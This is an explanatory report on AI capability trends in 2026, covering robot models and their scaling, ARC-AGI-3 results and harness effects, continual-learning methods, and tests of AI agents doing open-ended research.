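*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a firm that sells robot evaluations, tracks the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. This share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% by November. Language models now hold the top two places in Playground's overall ranking, which combines results from many benchmarks. Playground warns that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

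It projects that, if the recent pace holds, the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year. That projection is based on only three months of progress, most of which came from two new language models.

### Can language models see well enough to act?

Language models rose in these rankings after their spatial ability jumped. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched Astra by showing three-dimensional models Astra had made of a house, a circuit board and a car transmission. An OpenAI employee then connected Astra to a cheap robot arm with paintbrushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. After five rounds, it produced a striking likeness.

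These are demonstrations by the developer, but the outside tests partly support them. A model that steers around packages in an unfamiliar warehouse must be able to infer the layout of a room fairly well from camera images. Grasping requires much finer judgement. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Brooks quotes an estimate by his colleague Benjie Holson that robots trained on demonstrations are accurate to within about 1 to 3 centimetres, which is enough for folding towels but not for picking up matches.

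When a robot fails to grasp a dish, we can't tell from the test alone whether the model misjudged where the dish was or located it correctly but couldn't control the fingers. The distinction matters for predicting progress because better training on images could fix the first problem, while the second requires practice at moving and probably better hands.

### Do robot models have scaling laws?

If robot models improve predictably with more data, the hundredfold growth in data since 2025 should matter a great deal. The main evidence comes from Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. The company pretrained models on different amounts of its data, trained each one further on 16 sets of tasks, and measured how far the models' predicted movements were from what people had actually done. The error followed

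L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

where D is the number of recorded movements in pretraining, and D_c and α are fitted constants. This is the shape of the data term in the Chinchilla formula, without a floor. It can't hold forever, because two people never fold a shirt in exactly the same way, so no model could predict every movement perfectly.

Model size also affected whether further training helped. A model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept getting better. Researchers had seen language models stall in this way only at around 10 million parameters. Generalist suggests that physical skill needs a larger network before it benefits from more data. This would fit Moravec's observation, but three model sizes are weak evidence for the claim.

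Progress is also easier to measure in language, because the probability of the next token gives researchers one natural measure of loss. Generalist used two measures: the average distance between predicted and actual movements, and roughly whether the movements a model proposed were ones a person might make. When the company combined two kinds of data from one supplier, dexterity was about 3% worse on the first measure than with either kind alone, but better on the second. A model that has learned two good ways to pick up a bottle can look worse on average distance.

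In Generalist's blind comparisons, models with lower error succeeded more often on real robots. The company also says that GEN-1.5 was still improving after eight months of continuous pretraining. So robot learning probably has scaling laws of some kind, but the best evidence comes from one company's private data. It is too early to say how much data a given level of reliability would require.

### Simulation, video and world models

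Simulation is the cheapest way to give robots more practice. Goldberg says it works well for flying, walking and even backflips, but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. Contact depends on tiny deformations and on friction from microscopic roughness, which are very hard to measure and model. Robots that learn to grasp in simulation often fail with real objects.

GEN-1.5 suggests a way around part of this problem. Although its pretraining included no simulated data, researchers could show it a task in a simulator and a real robot would then carry it out. The simulated example only has to show the goal and the rough movement, because the model already learned about real contact in pretraining. Generalist reports this for only some tasks.

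Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat images. Still, Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that its models begin to transfer skills from human videos to robots as they scale up. Wearable devices are a compromise between video and controlling a robot remotely. They can record hand movements more precisely than ordinary video, and the wearer works at a natural speed and feels the objects, while a remote operator usually feels very little.

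Learned world models, which Yann LeCun sees as essential, so far play a supporting role in π0.7 by generating pictures of each finished step. These pictures help the robot with unfamiliar scenes, but a picture of a plate in a rack doesn't show how hard to grip the plate.

### Brooks and the data collectors

Many technology leaders expect data to solve the problem soon. The Robot Report names Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA among those who think humanoid robots could perform surgery, replace factory workers or serve as butlers within a few years. They reason by analogy with language models, where general methods with enough data outperformed rules that people had built by hand over decades.

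Brooks thinks the analogy leaves out work that people did first. Speech recognition starts from sound that engineers have already split into frequency bands, using techniques from the telephone industry. Image networks copy part of the structure of an animal's visual cortex, and language models receive text already cut into tokens. In each case people knew which information to keep, because they had long recorded speech, pictures and writing for other people to use. Nobody knows this for touch. He thinks companies that train humanoids on video alone, as Tesla and Figure say they do, are collecting the wrong data, and he calls the idea of humanoids soon doing all human manual work "pure fantasy thinking". He expects the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. (Brooks's own company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes with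 the firms he criticises.)

Some results since then count against Brooks. His essay cites Holson's list of 15 tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Three months later, in a post called *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*, Physical Intelligence reported solving a series of very difficult challenge tasks. But it had trained its model further for those tasks, and Brooks had already objected that robots filmed doing one task well generalise poorly beyond it. GEN-1.5's ability to learn from one demonstration is a better answer to that objection, at least for short tasks.

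Neither result settles Brooks's claim, which is about robots with human-like hands doing everything that people do. Generalist recorded its demonstrations with handheld grippers, and π0.7 folded shirts with simple two-fingered ones, a design that dates from the 1960s. Nature Will says its model can control human-like hands, but its press release gives no success rates.

Goldberg takes a position between the two sides. He accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but doubts that investors will wait long enough. He advises combining learning with conventional engineering, putting robots to work on narrow jobs, and using the data from those jobs to learn related skills. Ambi, which he co-founded, takes this approach to sorting parcels. Its machines have sorted over 100 million packages in 22 robot-years, or about 520 an hour. They drop one a few times an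 hour, a failure rate of somewhat under 1%, and people still have to step in.

The deployments of late 2026 look most like what Goldberg recommends. In October, Physical Intelligence announced in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) that other companies could train its models on their own data through an online service. Nakamura's Japanese report *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業* (2026) describes two firms that already use the models. Weave's robots fold clothes at a San Francisco laundry, and Ultra's pack warehouse orders. Such customers still have to connect and adjust their machines, test them on site and deal with failures. Physical Intelligence says that people intervene remotely, and one of its partners says that the latest model leaves them less fatigued. The partner also says that each new model has raised its success rate.

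So general models do useful work in a few narrow jobs, which supports the data collectors' claim that one model can serve many machines. The business is still unproven. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) quotes the company as saying, "Real-world robotic applications are not easy."

Humanoids are further behind. AIAIAI.FYI's news digest *Robotics & physical AI* reports that Agility's humanoid Digit will be tried out in aircraft inspections at a US Air Force base, under an 18-month development contract. Inspection mostly requires moving around and looking, and the simulated humanoids did much better at those than at handling dishes.

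## How well do models cope with unfamiliar tasks and open-ended work?

Language models, like robots, need far more practice than people do. A person would need about a thousand lifetimes to read a model's training text, so the model may cope only with what resembles that text. Researchers have tested this by comparing how much experience people and models need, and by giving models unfamiliar tasks.

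### A child's 100 million words

The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to pretrain language models on about as much language as a child encounters. The organisers start from an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or at most 84 million by age 12, which they round up to 100 million in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). Llama 3's training text was roughly 100,000 times as long.

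More than half of the BabyLM text is transcribed or scripted speech, but only about 5% is speech addressed to children, because fewer than 10 million transcribed words of it are available. The winning entries still beat some models trained on trillions of words, though entrants could train on the text as many times as they liked. The challenge mostly tests grammar and basic language understanding, so learning grammar doesn't seem to require a huge corpus. Large models probably need most of their extra text for facts and rarer skills, and they have a far wider range of those than any 12-year-old.

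Children also learn from more than words. Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have sent about 10^15 bytes to the brain, about 50 times as much data as the text used to train a large model in 2024. However, most of those bytes repeat what the child saw a moment earlier, and children born blind still learn to speak and reason well. *The 2nd BabyLM Challenge* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2024) announced a track with a corpus that was half plain text and half text paired with images. None of the entries in that track beat the organisers' baselines.

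Evolution gives children a head start too, but probably not as stored knowledge. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, roughly as much as 200 million tokens of text, and only part of it concerns the brain. That is too little to hold a large body of facts, but the genome could specify a good way of learning.

A trained model also learns new tasks much faster than its pretraining would suggest, because examples in a prompt can change what it does without changing its parameters. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences of Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. Google reported that the model translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit in such tests comes from the example sentences rather than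 the grammar book's explanations, so the models were not learning the way a linguist would.

It therefore makes more sense to compare pretraining with evolution and childhood combined, and learning from a prompt with an adult's first attempts at something new.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the best-known test of those first attempts. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it consists of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player has a few keys, an undo key and sometimes a click, and must work out without instructions what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

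A model's score on each level depends on how many actions it needed compared with a person:

level score = (human actions/model actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median among people who finished the level, and the ratio can't exceed 1.15. A model that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25% on that level. At five times as many, it would score 4%, and the test stops it at that point. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the first is worth a fifteenth of the total. A model that matched people on the first level of every such game and then got stuck would score 6.7%.

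When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, at 0.50%, so models were failing even the introductory levels or finishing them very inefficiently. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two newer models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

Scores then rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* record the jumps in July and September, and ARC Prize's *Results* adds the autumn models.

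| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

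The scores from October onwards probably depend on each developer's own context management, so Astra's 99.9% is a better comparison for them than its 62.7%.

### Why one model has two scores

Astra's two scores differ because of the harness, the software that shows the model each frame of the game and passes its actions back. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the problem using the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. After every action, the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and short notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters.

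OpenAI kept the reasoning but, instead of deleting old moves, used compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. On the public games, which are easier than those used for official scores, Sol's result rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on these games. When the foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person solves them all.

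Keeping its reasoning raised Astra's score even more, from 62.7% to 98.6% at the highest reasoning effort. The 99.9% came from a run at a lower effort. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's context management.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, told The Decoder that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but he could accept it if the settings and cost were clearly reported. The higher score seems a better measure of whether a model can learn a new game, since a human player also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. The lower score measures whether the model can choose what to write down before it loses the rest, which matters in long projects.

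### Does novelty still defeat these models?

At its highest reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in ARC Prize's games, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models began to finish the games. Astra wrote compact notes in its own shorthand, recording where each object was and which moves had to happen in which order. But computing for the run cost about $315 per game, while human testers were paid roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

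Developers may, however, have trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize thinks this happened, deliberately or not, with its older grid puzzles, since a model can generate and solve millions of practice puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, although nobody had told it which colours the numbers stood for.

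ARC-AGI-3 makes this harder. The official games are secret and differ from the public ones, and the designers rejected games that were too similar. They judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. But a developer could still train a model on thousands of invented games with hidden rules. The model would then learn a skill more general than memorising answers but narrower than coping with anything new.

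Smaller models can score well on one type of puzzle and badly on another. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an older benchmark of static grid puzzles, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, which uses unknown games that the model has to explore. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. Either exploring an unknown game takes abilities that static puzzles don't test, or these models had practised the puzzles and not the games. It is also unclear how far practice explains the leading models' scores on ARC-AGI-3. Testing those models on unfamiliar problems in a quite different format would help to settle this.

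Some of the early failures may have come from the pictures rather than the hidden rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text, and people no longer needed fewer steps than models, as they usually do. The text versions couldn't reproduce every spatial puzzle exactly, so this is only a rough check. The ARC Prize Foundation had concluded that perception was not the main obstacle, because Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game when researchers gave it a hand-built harness with the right strategy. With the same harness, it still scored 0% on another game.

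These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models fail whenever a task is new. They support the narrower claim that work without a definite goal remains difficult. ARC Prize says that Astra's score is not proof of general intelligence, because the games follow fixed rules and each has a definite goal. Players know at once when they have won a level, whereas someone asked to improve a school or a research programme may never find out whether they chose the right goal.

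### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever claims that models generalise much worse than people, in that training on one task helps them less with others. In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he imagined one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. He suspects that companies choose their reinforcement learning tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would help to explain why models do so well on tests and then make baffling mistakes in practical work. In one of his examples, a model fixes a bug but introduces a second one, and when told about the second, brings back the first.

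LeCun's comparison with learner drivers seems to support him, but driverless cars have to meet a much higher standard than passing a driving test. Transformer reports that the system in Waymo's driverless cars has covered more than 200 million miles. That is over 130,000 times as far as a learner in Florida would drive in the 50 supervised hours needed for a licence, at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's system, however, has to drive unsupervised and handle dangers that most drivers never meet.

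The best reply to Sutskever is that recent models have become good at things far from most of their training. Astra needed less experience of each new game than people did. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, the simulated robot benchmark, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, and outperformed most systems built to control robots. Anthropic says the model also improved on tasks it had never been explicitly trained on. Outsiders can't see how much related data the company used, though, and neither result measures how much training the model needed to become so adaptable. Sutskever could be right that people learn from less, even if models eventually generalise well enough for most purposes.

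### Learning that lasts

Sutskever also argues that people owe much of their ability to learning on the job. He points out that a person starts with far less knowledge than a large model and keeps learning for life. A model mostly stops learning after training. When Astra finishes a game, its parameters are unchanged, and everything it has worked out is in its notes and conversation history. Researchers use the term continual learning for lasting improvement from use after training, without the loss of existing abilities.

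The obvious method is to keep adjusting the parameters, but the same parameters serve many skills. Suppose a training program takes one small step to reduce the loss on a new task. The loss on an old task changes to approximately

L_old − η(g_old · g_new)

Here η is the size of the step, and each g is a gradient, the direction in which that task's loss rises fastest. Learning the new task lowers the old task's loss if the two gradients point in similar directions, and raises it if they point in opposite directions. When a network already does the old task well, its loss on that task is near a low point and g_old is almost zero, so a large step in nearly any direction raises that loss.

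Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 how severely new training can make a network forget what it learned before. They taught a small network to add one to other numbers, then to add two, and it soon lost the ability to do the first set of sums. The usual remedy is to mix old training material with the new, so that both continue to shape the network's weights. A developer can do this when it updates a model for everyone. It is much less practical when each customer has a separate copy that learns from them every day, and a copy that keeps changing may no longer behave as it did when the developer tested it.

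Developers mostly work around the problem with long prompts, notes from earlier sessions, and retrieval, which searches a store of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. These methods work well for facts and explicit instructions, such as which supplier needs a signed form, but less well for judgement that people build up over hundreds of cases and can't fully explain. Notes help only if the model wrote down the right thing and finds it again, and Astra's low score with the standard harness shows how much this can matter.

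Several experiments have tried to change a model's parameters without making it forget much. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, gave a network a large table of memory slots and had each token use only a few of them. To teach the network new facts, they changed only the slots that those facts used much more than ordinary text did. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the model's score on older questions by 89%, while their method cut it by 11% and taught it about as much.

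*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) trains models to write their own study notes. The model reads a passage, writes out its implications, and trains on the result. Reinforcement learning rewards notes that help the updated model answer questions without seeing the passage. Accuracy rose to 47%, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone, but the model gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned later ones.

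In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used a model's ability to learn from its prompt to teach it new skills. One copy of the model sees a demonstration of a skill, and a second copy, which doesn't see the demonstration, learns to respond as the first would. Because the second copy trains on its own attempts, its behaviour changes less than if it imitated someone else's text. The researchers report that a single model learned several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones. But this was a laboratory test of a few skills, which is much less than an employee learns over months in a job.

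### Research questions without an answer key

Research involves long work on new problems, and its results have no simple score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of work with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central questions of two AI papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but were not yet public, then had researchers who had written the papers grade the results. The agent couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

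The research question in one paper was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. In the other, it was how a model that makes predictions from tables can detect that new data differs from its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and full web access.

The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The graders thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own, but they rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

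The agents went wrong mainly in deciding what to do next. Each started with its most ambitious idea, tested it on small or artificial data, and dropped it when the test failed. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The one working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model and, when none worked, concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

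Feedback didn't help much. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have questioned the approach. They did not invent or hide results, and they dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, which made the papers more accurate but no more interesting.

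Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw almost all the same failures, so the problems weren't confined to one model or one company's agent software. But both models are older than Astra and Fable 5.2, and the study doesn't show how the newer models would do.

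AI-written papers have sometimes passed ordinary peer review. One of three manuscripts from Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop in 2025. But a developer can submit many papers and publicise only the successes, and conference reviews are partly random. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same submissions, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

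### Are messy tasks falling behind?

Benchmarks tend to use self-contained tasks with clear results. As Lee points out, people at work also have to decide what needs doing, deal with others and adjust when goals change, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. If models improve mainly on what tests can score, benchmark results could become a less reliable guide to the abilities people want.

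In software, automated tests can be compared directly with human judgment of the same work. In March 2026 METR reported that open-source maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, and the maintainers also rejected some changes written by people, but the test results still clearly overstated how much of the AI-written work was ready to use.

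That shows a gap but not a growing one. In the original time-horizon study, Kwa and colleagues found that agents improved at about the same rate on messier tasks as on cleaner ones. If that still holds, agents are worse at messy work but improving at it about as quickly. However, even the messiest tasks in that study could be scored by a program.

In late 2026, three models with nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning of unfamiliar games, scored much lower on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Hindustan Times reports that Gemini 4 Carbon had the best AutomationBench score, 53.9%, while Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% and Astra 41.4%. Learning an unfamiliar game evidently doesn't guarantee competence at office work, though it isn't clear how poor these results are without a human score on the same workflows.

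On the other side, an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop, with its own windows, drivers and file storage. The task was much longer and more loosely specified than a typical benchmark problem. But this was a single demonstration by the model's developer, there were many published examples to learn from, and the agents could test the code at every stage.

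In research, too, progress may depend on whether developers can find something to test against. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study noticed many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but they listed the serious ones among many minor complaints. If such a reviewer could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its verdicts as a score for RL, as they use proof checkers in mathematics. The study couldn't show whether the reviewers can do this, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Finding out would require giving the same reviewers both good and bad papers.
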